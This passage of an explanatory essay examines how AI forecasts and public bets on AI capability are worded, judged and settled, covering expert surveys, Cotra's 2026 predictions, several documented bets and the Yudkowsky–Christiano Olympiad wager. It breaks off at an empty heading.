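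Definitions that appear to describe the same event can produce very different dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence), and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply (full automation of labour). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, although the dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

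Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are 69 years apart, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away.

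Some may also have pictured employers actually replacing their workers, although the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible. The mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it in their own summary when they write that full automation of labour requires "economic deployment" as well as capability.

The form of a question affects the answers even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, such as the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years. They gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate answers, so the survey averages them. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing usually shifts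 forecasts by 10 to 15 years. Quoting "2047" without the question therefore hides the fact that a different questionnaire could easily have moved the date by a decade.

Some disagreement would remain even with better wording. 80,000 Hours compares two groups that used roughly the same definition of AGI as the strong Metaculus question. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people who have been accurate in forecasting tournaments, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2047. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. Part of the gap reflects AI progress between the two dates, including the release of ChatGPT. But since both groups were forecasting the same event, the rest of the gap is a disagreement about the future.

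### Whether the proxy measures the right thing

A question can have clear rules and still be about the wrong thing. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity to deal with this problem when they tried to measure personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to AI.

To test a claim about AI capability, researchers can separate the ability from the task and the scoring method. In the GSM8K benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and a model scores a point when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. A problem with any of the three can make the score misleading. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, uses numbers that students can handle without a calculator, so a model's success on AIME problems would not show that it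 could solve similar problems with larger numbers.

Researchers can test some of these links. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others. Scores on these benchmarks should also track each other more closely than they track scores for other abilities. If maths scores tracked poetry-writing scores just as closely, the maths benchmarks might be measuring something broader, such as the size of the model.

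Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined the ability being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Forecasts of when AI will score 90% on a benchmark are subject to the same weaknesses, so the score will settle the forecast but may provide little evidence about AI's ability to reason.

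Question writers often have to choose between events that are easy to score and events that matter. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* assesses a widely discussed scenario for the near future of AI. One reader commented that people could rigorously grade the scenario's predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but that its claims about alignment, meaning whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended, were nearly impossible to grade before something went badly wrong.

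Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, published forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She defined this as the leading AI company being able to fire its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress, though she called the 25% "pretty arbitrary". The definition stays close to what people care about, but no company is likely to run the experiment, so the answer would have to come from somebody's estimate.

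### Why easily specified tasks may fall early

The choice of proxies can also make AI look more capable than it is. Forecasters look for tasks with clear instructions and results that anyone can check, and AI developers look for the same features in training tasks. If a computer can check each answer, a system can attempt millions of problems and learn from its successes. Forecasters who pick tasks because they are easy to settle will therefore tend to pick tasks that developers can train on. When Cotra reviewed her predictions in an August post on Planned Obsolescence, she acknowledged in a footnote that her tasks were "disproportionately easier for AI systems" for this reason.

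Developers may also aim at the proxy itself. Sarma and colleagues call this a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. They also expect prediction markets to give earlier dates for AGI than surveys do, because markets need narrow, checkable definitions and a narrow target is easier to hit.

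Mathematics fits this account well. In 2023, the researchers in the Grace survey expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of today's top journals and 27 years to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but only 17 years to learn to wire a new house. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after three years, although Alpöge guided the work. The researchers may have judged difficulty by how hard the work is for people, and given too little weight to a computer's ability to check a proof line by line.

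But a task that is easy to describe is not always easy for AI. Most people could list what organising a wedding involves, and anyone could see whether a model Ferrari has its wheels on. It matters more whether a system can practise the task many times and find out quickly whether it succeeded. A system can attempt a proof thousands of times in a day, while a wedding takes months and needs caterers, who would not agree to practice runs. The bias is therefore strongest for work that happens entirely on a computer and has answers a program can mark. The gap between passing the proxy and having the broad ability is also uncertain, and may be a few months or many years.

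A strict question can resolve negatively even when the system has the ability. The Metaculus rule about SAT exams would disqualify a system that had trained on too many of them, even if it had the ability being tested. A system may also have an ability that nobody has demonstrated because the test is expensive or dull. Loosening the rules reduces the risk of missing a real ability, but it gives people more room to argue about the outcome and makes it easier for a system to pass without the ability.

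### Ten predictions for 2026

Cotra's forecasts included ten tasks, two in each of five areas. She gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of the easier tasks by 31 December 2026, and a 20% chance of managing each of the harder ones. If her probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. In August she reviewed all ten, with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

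| | 80% prediction | August | 20% prediction | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
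| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel from one paragraph | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Unclear |

The Olympiad prediction was the easiest to settle because the competition had a fixed set of problems, a known date and an established marking scheme. It took place in July, and several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42. It was equally clear that AI had not yet planned an entire wedding. Cotra reasoned that businesses had every incentive to offer such a service and that she would have heard about the first wedding planned this way.

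The Pokémon question took slightly more interpretation. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May after months of play, and in June Fable finished another in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to a ten-year-old's time. In Slay the Spire 2, a card game, AI agents had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 at a slightly higher one. They had also used software designed for that game, which her rules did not allow.

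The birthday party was unclear for a different reason. Cotra thought that AI had every component skill, but she could find no documented case. Fable thought it had probably happened without being recorded, and Sol thought it probably hadn't happened. Cotra added that an AI system might manage it only with more setup and higher computing costs than anyone would want for a child's party. In her January post, she had anticipated part of this difficulty by allowing a system to spend about as much on computing as a person would charge for the same work, and by leaving cases that nobody could test directly to the judgement of well-informed friends.

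Several visual novels on sale were advertised as made almost entirely by AI, but Cotra suspected that most had needed more human help than a one-paragraph prompt. She still thought a well-equipped system could probably meet her rule. On films, the two models' first assessments seemed more favorable than the evidence justified. When she asked for specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

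Cotra's score depends heavily on how a judge interprets the wording of three unclear cases. If the results as of August had been final, a strict judge would have accepted only Pokémon and the Olympiad, giving an average Brier score of 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A lenient judge would also have accepted the visual novel, the party and the mathematics paper. Four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would then have come true, giving a score of 0.16, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from these probabilities.

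Cotra concluded that, overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She put mathematics well ahead, game play and game design a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on schedule. By early March, she already considered her software forecast too conservative. But she declined to raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes, such as the automation of AI research, by a matching amount, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify.

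The prediction about a mathematics paper was the hardest to judge. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Several people told Cotra that the agents still could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. Her wording required a paper, but she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she concluded that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit".

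The case for "yes" has since become much stronger. On 2 December Anthropic released a paper, credited to a Claude model, that solves the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller closed part of the space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. The paper is only five pages long, and the title of a news report by Antipov (2026) contrasts this with the problem's long history: *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"). The next day Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered two proofs of another famous conjecture, VP versus VNP, in theoretical computer science, a field that Cotra's prediction also included.

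A computer check establishes that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files accompanying mathematics papers by OpenAI's systems did not state the theorem the paper claimed. The invariant subspace proof passed this test as well. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt it independently and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. That mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class.

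Few people would now doubt that AI can produce mathematics fit for a top journal. But Cotra's rule was that AI should write the paper from scratch, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument in Claude's paper and improved the presentation. A strict judge could still answer "no" because people helped with the writing, the skill that Cotra's critics had said was missing.

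## Public bets on AI capability and how they were settled

People who lose a bet about AI can give up the broad claim behind it, keep a narrower version, or say the test was bad. The last reply is sometimes an excuse and sometimes a fair point, and what the loser said before the result helps show which. Someone who accepted the test and rejects it only after losing has changed the standard, unlike someone who pointed out the flaw in advance.

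Five bets made between 2022 and 2025 are well documented, mainly because the bettors were keen bloggers and forum users. Two are over, and the side that expected faster progress won both. Because these five were chosen for their documentation, they cannot show how bets on AI usually turn out.

### Combining objects in a picture

In spring 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It could draw most objects but often combined them wrongly. Given the description "an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick", it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, compared DALL·E to a "bag-of-words model", which registers the words in a sentence but not how they fit together. Researchers call the ability to combine words and objects correctly compositionality.

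Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected better models to solve most of these problems within months. A reader called Vitor replied that the failures showed that the models lacked an internal model of the world. Vitor thought that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", about as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet and asked for ideas for a test. Alexander proposed five descriptions, including the fox and "a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail". Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would make ten images for each description. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the five, one of the ten images was right in every detail. Otherwise he would pay Vitor $100. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

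The test was easier than it sounds because only the best image for each scene counted. A model that drew each scene correctly one time in ten would have a 65% chance of getting a given scene right at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a 77% chance of getting at least three of the five scenes right. Vitor noticed soon after agreeing to the bet that this rule favored Alexander, but didn't think it right to pull out.

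Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had drawn three of the scenes. The images showed robots in place of people because some models refused to draw humans. Alexander later wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to allow this, but Vitor denied it. Readers objected to the announcement for other reasons too, so Edwin Chen of Surge AI had his professional labellers grade the images. They accepted one scene out of five. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the robot farmer did not look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

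Arguments over grading continued as models improved. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023, but in January 2024 his team accepted only two scenes from DALL·E 3. Chen wrote in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that most of the basketballs that should have been red looked orange. His graders also had to decide who should wear the hat in "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat". Late that year, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3, a newer Google model, four out of five. Alexander gave it only three, because he could see no lipstick on the fox. He could not reach Chen for a ruling and decided to wait for the deadline.

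On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to count the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander took the result as support for his view that "real understanding" is only pattern matching at a deeper level. He admitted that GPT-4o still failed on a longer description that a smart person could have followed.

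In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander reported that Vitor had conceded. He also apologised for slightly changing the terms, and for announcing victory, retracting it and announcing it again without consulting Vitor. Vitor said he had been slightly too pessimistic, but maintained that the five descriptions were a bit too easy and that AI still struggled to follow many instructions at once.

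Vitor's reply was partly fair. He had criticised the ten tries in 2022, before the result was known, and had said then that the bet could make intuitions precise but could not settle the question scientifically. But he had accepted the five descriptions. He also pointed out that he would have won a two-year bet. That is true by Chen's count, but it barely supports his original claim, because if the problem had required human-level AI, a third year of ordinary progress should not have been enough.

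Gary Marcus, who had often criticised image models for the same failures, granted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he describes asking GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Marcus also suspected that the five published descriptions were in the training data. Alexander answered that GPT-4o did just as well on new descriptions of similar difficulty. One of Marcus's trials supports Alexander, since GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it.

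Marcus had not changed his criteria, whether or not his suspicion about training data was right. He had stayed out of the bet because he thought it was a bad test, and in June 2022 he had written that success on particular descriptions mattered less than whether the general problem went away. Alexander, however, overstated what he had bet on. He opened his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", but three good pictures out of fifty would have been enough to win.

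### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one in their favour. The milestones were:

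- more than 80% in every subject of MMLU
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- more than 80% on the hardest problems in the programming benchmark APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a single training run costing $1 billion or using a comparably extreme amount of computation
- a robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed
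- Tesla software that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against $500 on 2030.

Readers complained that the odds didn't fit the dispute. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no reason to take the 2030 bet unless they were also at least 75% sure that two milestones would be reached. Barnett thought he would probably lose, but he stood to gain three times what he risked, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. His offer didn't mean that he thought the milestones were far off.

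The LessWrong poster, who soon retracted his post, also doubted some of the milestones. He thought an AI could become dangerous by being very good at software engineering, even if it couldn't drive or handle dishes. If Barnett and Besiroglu had won because robots were still clumsy, he could fairly have objected that the bet hadn't tested his concern. That objection would not have applied to MMLU and APPS, which he had picked as likely in the future he feared.

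In June 2022 a Google model called Minerva scored over 50% on MATH. The previous best score, about 7%, had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already old and small. After Minerva's result, Barnett downloaded the problems, apparently for the first time, and found that many needed only routine calculation. He had relied on other people's descriptions of how hard they were.

Barnett later found fault with nearly every item on the list and still defended only the dishwasher item. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so 80% was less impressive than it looked. If the computation used in training kept doubling every six months, developers would easily pass the $1 billion mark. Programs could pass the automatic checks in APPS without being correct. Most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime.

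Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. The Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point put their chance of winning at 8%. But Barnett conceded before anyone had shown that AI had reached two milestones. GPT-4's MMLU score was an average, so it did not show whether the model had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. One reader thought a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might settle the bet, but the terms counted the cost of one training run, not the price of the machine. Barnett wrote that he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early, and he thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if progress turned out to be slow.

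The loss led Barnett to move his median date for AI to transform the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. One reader argued that he should accept that dangerous AI was likely by 2029. Barnett refused because he saw a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and expected regulation or war to cause delays. That was a fair reply, since he had described the same gap when he made the bets. His complaints about the milestones are harder to excuse because he had helped write the list, but he called the flaws his own mistakes and paid up.

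### Six economics exams

By the time Barnett conceded, he had already made another bet, this time in favour of AI. Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. He and Barnett bet $500 each in January 2023. Barnett will win if an AI of his choice gets an A-minus or better on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029, with one attempt at each.

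Caplan agreed to mark the AI's answers as if a student had written them. Because Caplan had money on the result, Barnett could appeal to Alex Tabarrok, or to another economist they both accepted, who could throw out a flawed exam and substitute an earlier one. If the economist threw out more than four exams, the bet would be cancelled. Barnett paid his $500 in advance.

Two months later GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked its answers himself and warned that the margin was small. Caplan then marked them and gave GPT-4 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-best result in the class, as Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports. He was surprised and suspected that the training data included his blog post about the exam, but friends assured him that it did not. He then gave GPT-4 a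 different exam, and it got another A. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he compared himself to doubting Thomas, who believed only after touching the wounds.

Caplan's suspicion was much like the one Marcus later raised about the image bet. He could have used it to dismiss any good result, but a new exam tested it directly, and he accepted the result. Caplan changed his mind within months about whether AI could pass his exams, but two A's do not meet the terms of the bet, which still has more than two years to run.

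Caplan's broader view is that AI will resemble electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. He wrote this when he bet Holden Karnofsky on economic growth. Exam marks are weak evidence for or against this view. One reader of the exam bet joked that studies show little overlap between what AIs do in school and the skills they need at work, alluding to Caplan's argument that most schooling teaches few job skills. Caplan could therefore consistently say that an A proves little about the economy. But he could not fairly ignore the A, because he had cited the D as a reason to think AI is overrated.

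### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it cannot, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Each has promised to donate his own sum even if he wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

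Marcus and Brundage also agreed in writing beforehand that a win for Brundage, meaning AI success on eight tasks, would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" in artificial general intelligence. Marcus adapted the tasks from his own earlier proposals, so it would be hard for him to call them a poor test afterwards.

Seven of the tasks are things that many adults or trained professionals can do. AI must follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, write accurate short biographies, learn almost any new video game within hours, write legal briefs without inventing cases, produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The other three are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human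 involvement. Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, which must include at least one of these three.

That probably explains why 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. On related questions, forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and 90% for translating proofs. Brundage's odds make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. They made sense for Marcus if he thought his own chance was even slightly above 9%. A note added to the bet warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

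The bettors left the choice of judges for later, by mutual agreement. The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if it would be feasible with modest effort, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This avoids Cotra's problem with her birthday party, where the ability may have existed without a documented case, but the judges must estimate what a system could have done.

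Marcus and Brundage have already clarified two tasks. Biographies must now match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proofs task, they limited it to proofs that build on mathematics already available in a form computers can check, and required 20 successes out of 20. Such changes are fair when both sides accept them before anyone knows which side they will help.

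With about a year left, the judges may have to decide whether a mathematical proof can count as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. If it can, the Riemann hypothesis is an obvious candidate, but Alpöge guided that work for months. Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem may fit the rule about human involvement better, though the judges would also have to find it "paradigm-shifting".

If AI manages only seven tasks, Brundage could fairly say that the AI might still be general, since hardly any human could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. He and Marcus specified only what eight successes would show. He would still have to admit that he had been overconfident about the pace of progress.

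### Who decides

Besiroglu, like Barnett, went on to bet in favour of AI. In March 2025 he bet Litt that AI would be able to write outstanding number theory papers by March 2030, and Litt gave him three-to-one odds. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets the standard at papers published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance and use no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt will judge the result.

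| Bet | Chance of success above which it paid to bet on AI | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and Vitor | 50% | Gwern, if they disagreed | Alexander won in 2025 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's offer | 50% for 2026, 75% for 2030 | The bettors, mostly from public documents | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Caplan and Barnett | 50% | Caplan, with an appeal to Tabarrok | Runs until January 2029 |
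| Marcus and Brundage | 91% | A panel both sides accept | Runs until the end of 2027 |
| Litt and Besiroglu | 25% | Litt | Runs until March 2030; Litt expects to lose |

Litt and Besiroglu have described the terms differently. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt says the papers must be comparable to the best few published in 2025. The *Annals* publishes dozens of papers a year, so an AI paper could meet Besiroglu's version and fall short of Litt's. The cost limit is less likely to cause trouble. Willison reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that OpenAI put the cost of each of ten new results at under $2,000, although the company did not say how much it spent on problems its model failed to solve.

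Litt's power to decide the bet is less worrying because he does not seem determined to win. In February 2026, four years before the deadline, he announced that he expected to lose, though his odds a year earlier had implied at least 75% confidence that he would win. His reputation as a mathematician also depends on judging papers honestly. An outside judge has no stake in the result but may have little reason to stay involved, as Alexander found when he could no longer reach Chen.

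Bettors can avoid most of these problems by relying on an official statistic. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* depends on whether inflation-adjusted US economic output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession cannot win the bet. They will have much less to argue about than Alexander and Vitor, who disagreed over the colour of a basketball. But the result will depend on far more than AI capability, and the regulation or war that Barnett expected to slow AI's effects could decide it.

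## How far one outcome should move belief in a broad claim

When both sides accept a result, they still have to decide how much it should change their minds about the broad claim it tests. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued about whether AI will transform the world abruptly or gradually. They spent hours looking for events they would forecast differently, and the clearest one they found involved a mathematics contest for school students.

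### Abrupt or gradual

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to become far more capable than people, and both thought it could cause a catastrophe. They disagreed about the years before that. In an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano holds that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and that each generation will be somewhat more useful than the last. He had proposed testing this with the prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3 to 4% that was normal at the time.

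Christiano's main reason is economic. When few people work on a problem, one clever group can leap ahead. Once an industry is spending billions, people have already found the easy improvements, and most progress comes from many small ones. If an AI system could improve itself explosively within a day, Christiano would expect a system built years earlier to have done the same in a month, and so to have transformed the world first and more slowly.

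Yudkowsky expected the economy to look normal almost to the end. In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". He argued that a small change in design can have enormous effects. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the impact. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each split atom causes, on average, slightly less than one more to split, and grows explosively if it causes slightly more than one. Yudkowsky also thought regulation would stop early AI from doing much for the economy. For instance, laws that prevent people from building houses would also prevent AI from building them.

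### The path and the destination

Yudkowsky wrote that people who accept arguments like Christiano's get "caught flatfooted" by breakthroughs such as GPT-3 and AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. Christiano thought this was nonsense and replied that people who say events keep proving them right must be able to say beforehand what they expect. He offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, translation, self-driving cars and investment in AI.

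Yudkowsky offered little in return. He compared AI to a rocket climbing through turbulent air, and said he was more confident about what happens after it leaves the atmosphere. Someone who later defended him argued similarly that a person who understands physics can be confident that people will one day send a probe to the Moon, without knowing the year or what rockets will be able to do in five years.

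Christiano answered that a better view of technology should also give better predictions of everyday events, and that Yudkowsky's seemed to do badly on many of them. He accepted that he and Yudkowsky might expect the same near future. In that case, he said, Yudkowsky should stop claiming credit for his worldview's predictions.

Christiano was right about the credit, because someone who calls the path unpredictable cannot also cite surprises along it as evidence for a particular destination, unless the rival view made those surprises less likely. But his argument doesn't show that Yudkowsky was wrong about the destination. A person can know that a marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom without being any better than others at guessing its route.

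Yudkowsky thought that Christiano was making the narrower claims, since he ruled out many sudden jumps, and so should publish his forecasts for the next five years and get credit if they came true. Yudkowsky was willing to bet against a large enough set of these forecasts, even without a rival forecast for each one. A critic objected that Christiano would then take all the risk of being visibly wrong.

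Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to agree on terms for a bet. Yudkowsky suggested betting on the income from Codex, an early programming assistant from OpenAI. He would win if it grew in jumps, and Christiano would win if it grew smoothly. Neither knew how to measure jumpiness, and a company's income can be much smaller than the value of its product to users. Christiano proposed a bet that world output would grow by 10% in one year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, but he could win only if the world ended first.

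Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky record a later chat in which Cotra suggested choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on how many of the trends would break upwards within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected this to fail as well, because he and Christiano would both extend the same lines from past data and arrive at similar numbers, each convinced that his own view explained them.

In another chat between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that he expected AI to be like computers, aeroplanes, cars or "basically anything else", while Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons. Christiano then conceded that Yudkowsky would see it differently. Both forecast that AI would look much like other technologies in the near future, and each then added the ending he considered natural.

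### Gold by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, each worth seven points, over two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. In November 2021, a public forecast gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and put the chance at 16% or more.

Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at less than 4%. He then considered how a very impressive theorem-proving program would have done in the ten most recent contests. Gold looked unlikely in four, tough but possible in four, and possible in two. He had also underestimated how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% as the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in the contest.

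In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Mowshowitz quotes the final terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave a probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky one above 16%, that an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. They staked no money, but the winner would receive "epistemic credit", meaning that other people should give his opinions more weight. An existing challenge for AI at the olympiad required developers to release their system publicly, but both men dropped that condition because it had nothing to do with ability.

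### What a gold medal was worth

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for changing a belief when an outcome is known. The belief has to be written as odds, which are then multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the outcome under one view ÷ its probability under the other)

For a gold medal, the ratio is 16% ÷ 8% = 2 in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had given the two views even odds should move to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Forecasters sometimes express the ratio in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, so the gold medal provided 1 bit of evidence.

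If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, or about 1.10 in favour of Christiano's view. That is only 0.13 bits of evidence, which would have moved someone from even odds to 52% for Christiano. The table shows how each outcome would move people who start from different beliefs.

| Belief in Yudkowsky's view beforehand | After a gold | After no gold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
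| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |

Christiano would have needed between seven and eight results of "no gold" to cancel a single gold. This is fair because both men thought AI would probably not win, and an outcome that both views expect cannot favour either of them much.

The ratio also compares only these two views. Yudkowsky gave 84% to the outcome that did not happen, so his Brier score was 0.71, and Christiano's was 0.85. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. If a third theory had given gold a 50% chance, the result would have favored it over Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about three and over Christiano's by about six.

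These calculations assume that the two theories imply 16% and 8%. Suppose instead that each number has only a 50% chance of following from its author's theory. If it doesn't follow, the theory has no bearing on olympiads, and its author would have said 12% like anyone else. Yudkowsky's theory then gives gold a probability of 14% (0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 12%), and Christiano's gives it 10%. The ratio falls to 1.4, and a person who started at 50% should move only to 58%. If each number has only a 10% chance of following from the theory, the ratio is 1.07 and the person should move only to 52%.

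The way the two men arrived at their numbers gives good reason for such doubt. Yudkowsky doubled a public forecast and said he would have to look into it before going higher. Christiano doubled his own forecast from 4% to 8% after studying old papers and medal thresholds, which have nothing to do with whether AI progress is smooth. If he had stayed at 4%, the gold medal would have had a likelihood ratio of 4 and moved an undecided person to 80%. Christiano also said the prediction was hard to derive from any trend, because so few people had worked on theorem-proving programs.

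When Christiano restated the predictions in February 2022, he wrote that a gold should give Yudkowsky's opinions twice the weight of his own. A reader thought this was far too much, given how little effort either man had put into the question, and proposed a factor of about 1.05, which would move an undecided person from 50% to about 51%. Christiano largely agreed. He still endorsed this kind of weighting in general, but said it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way.

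### The result

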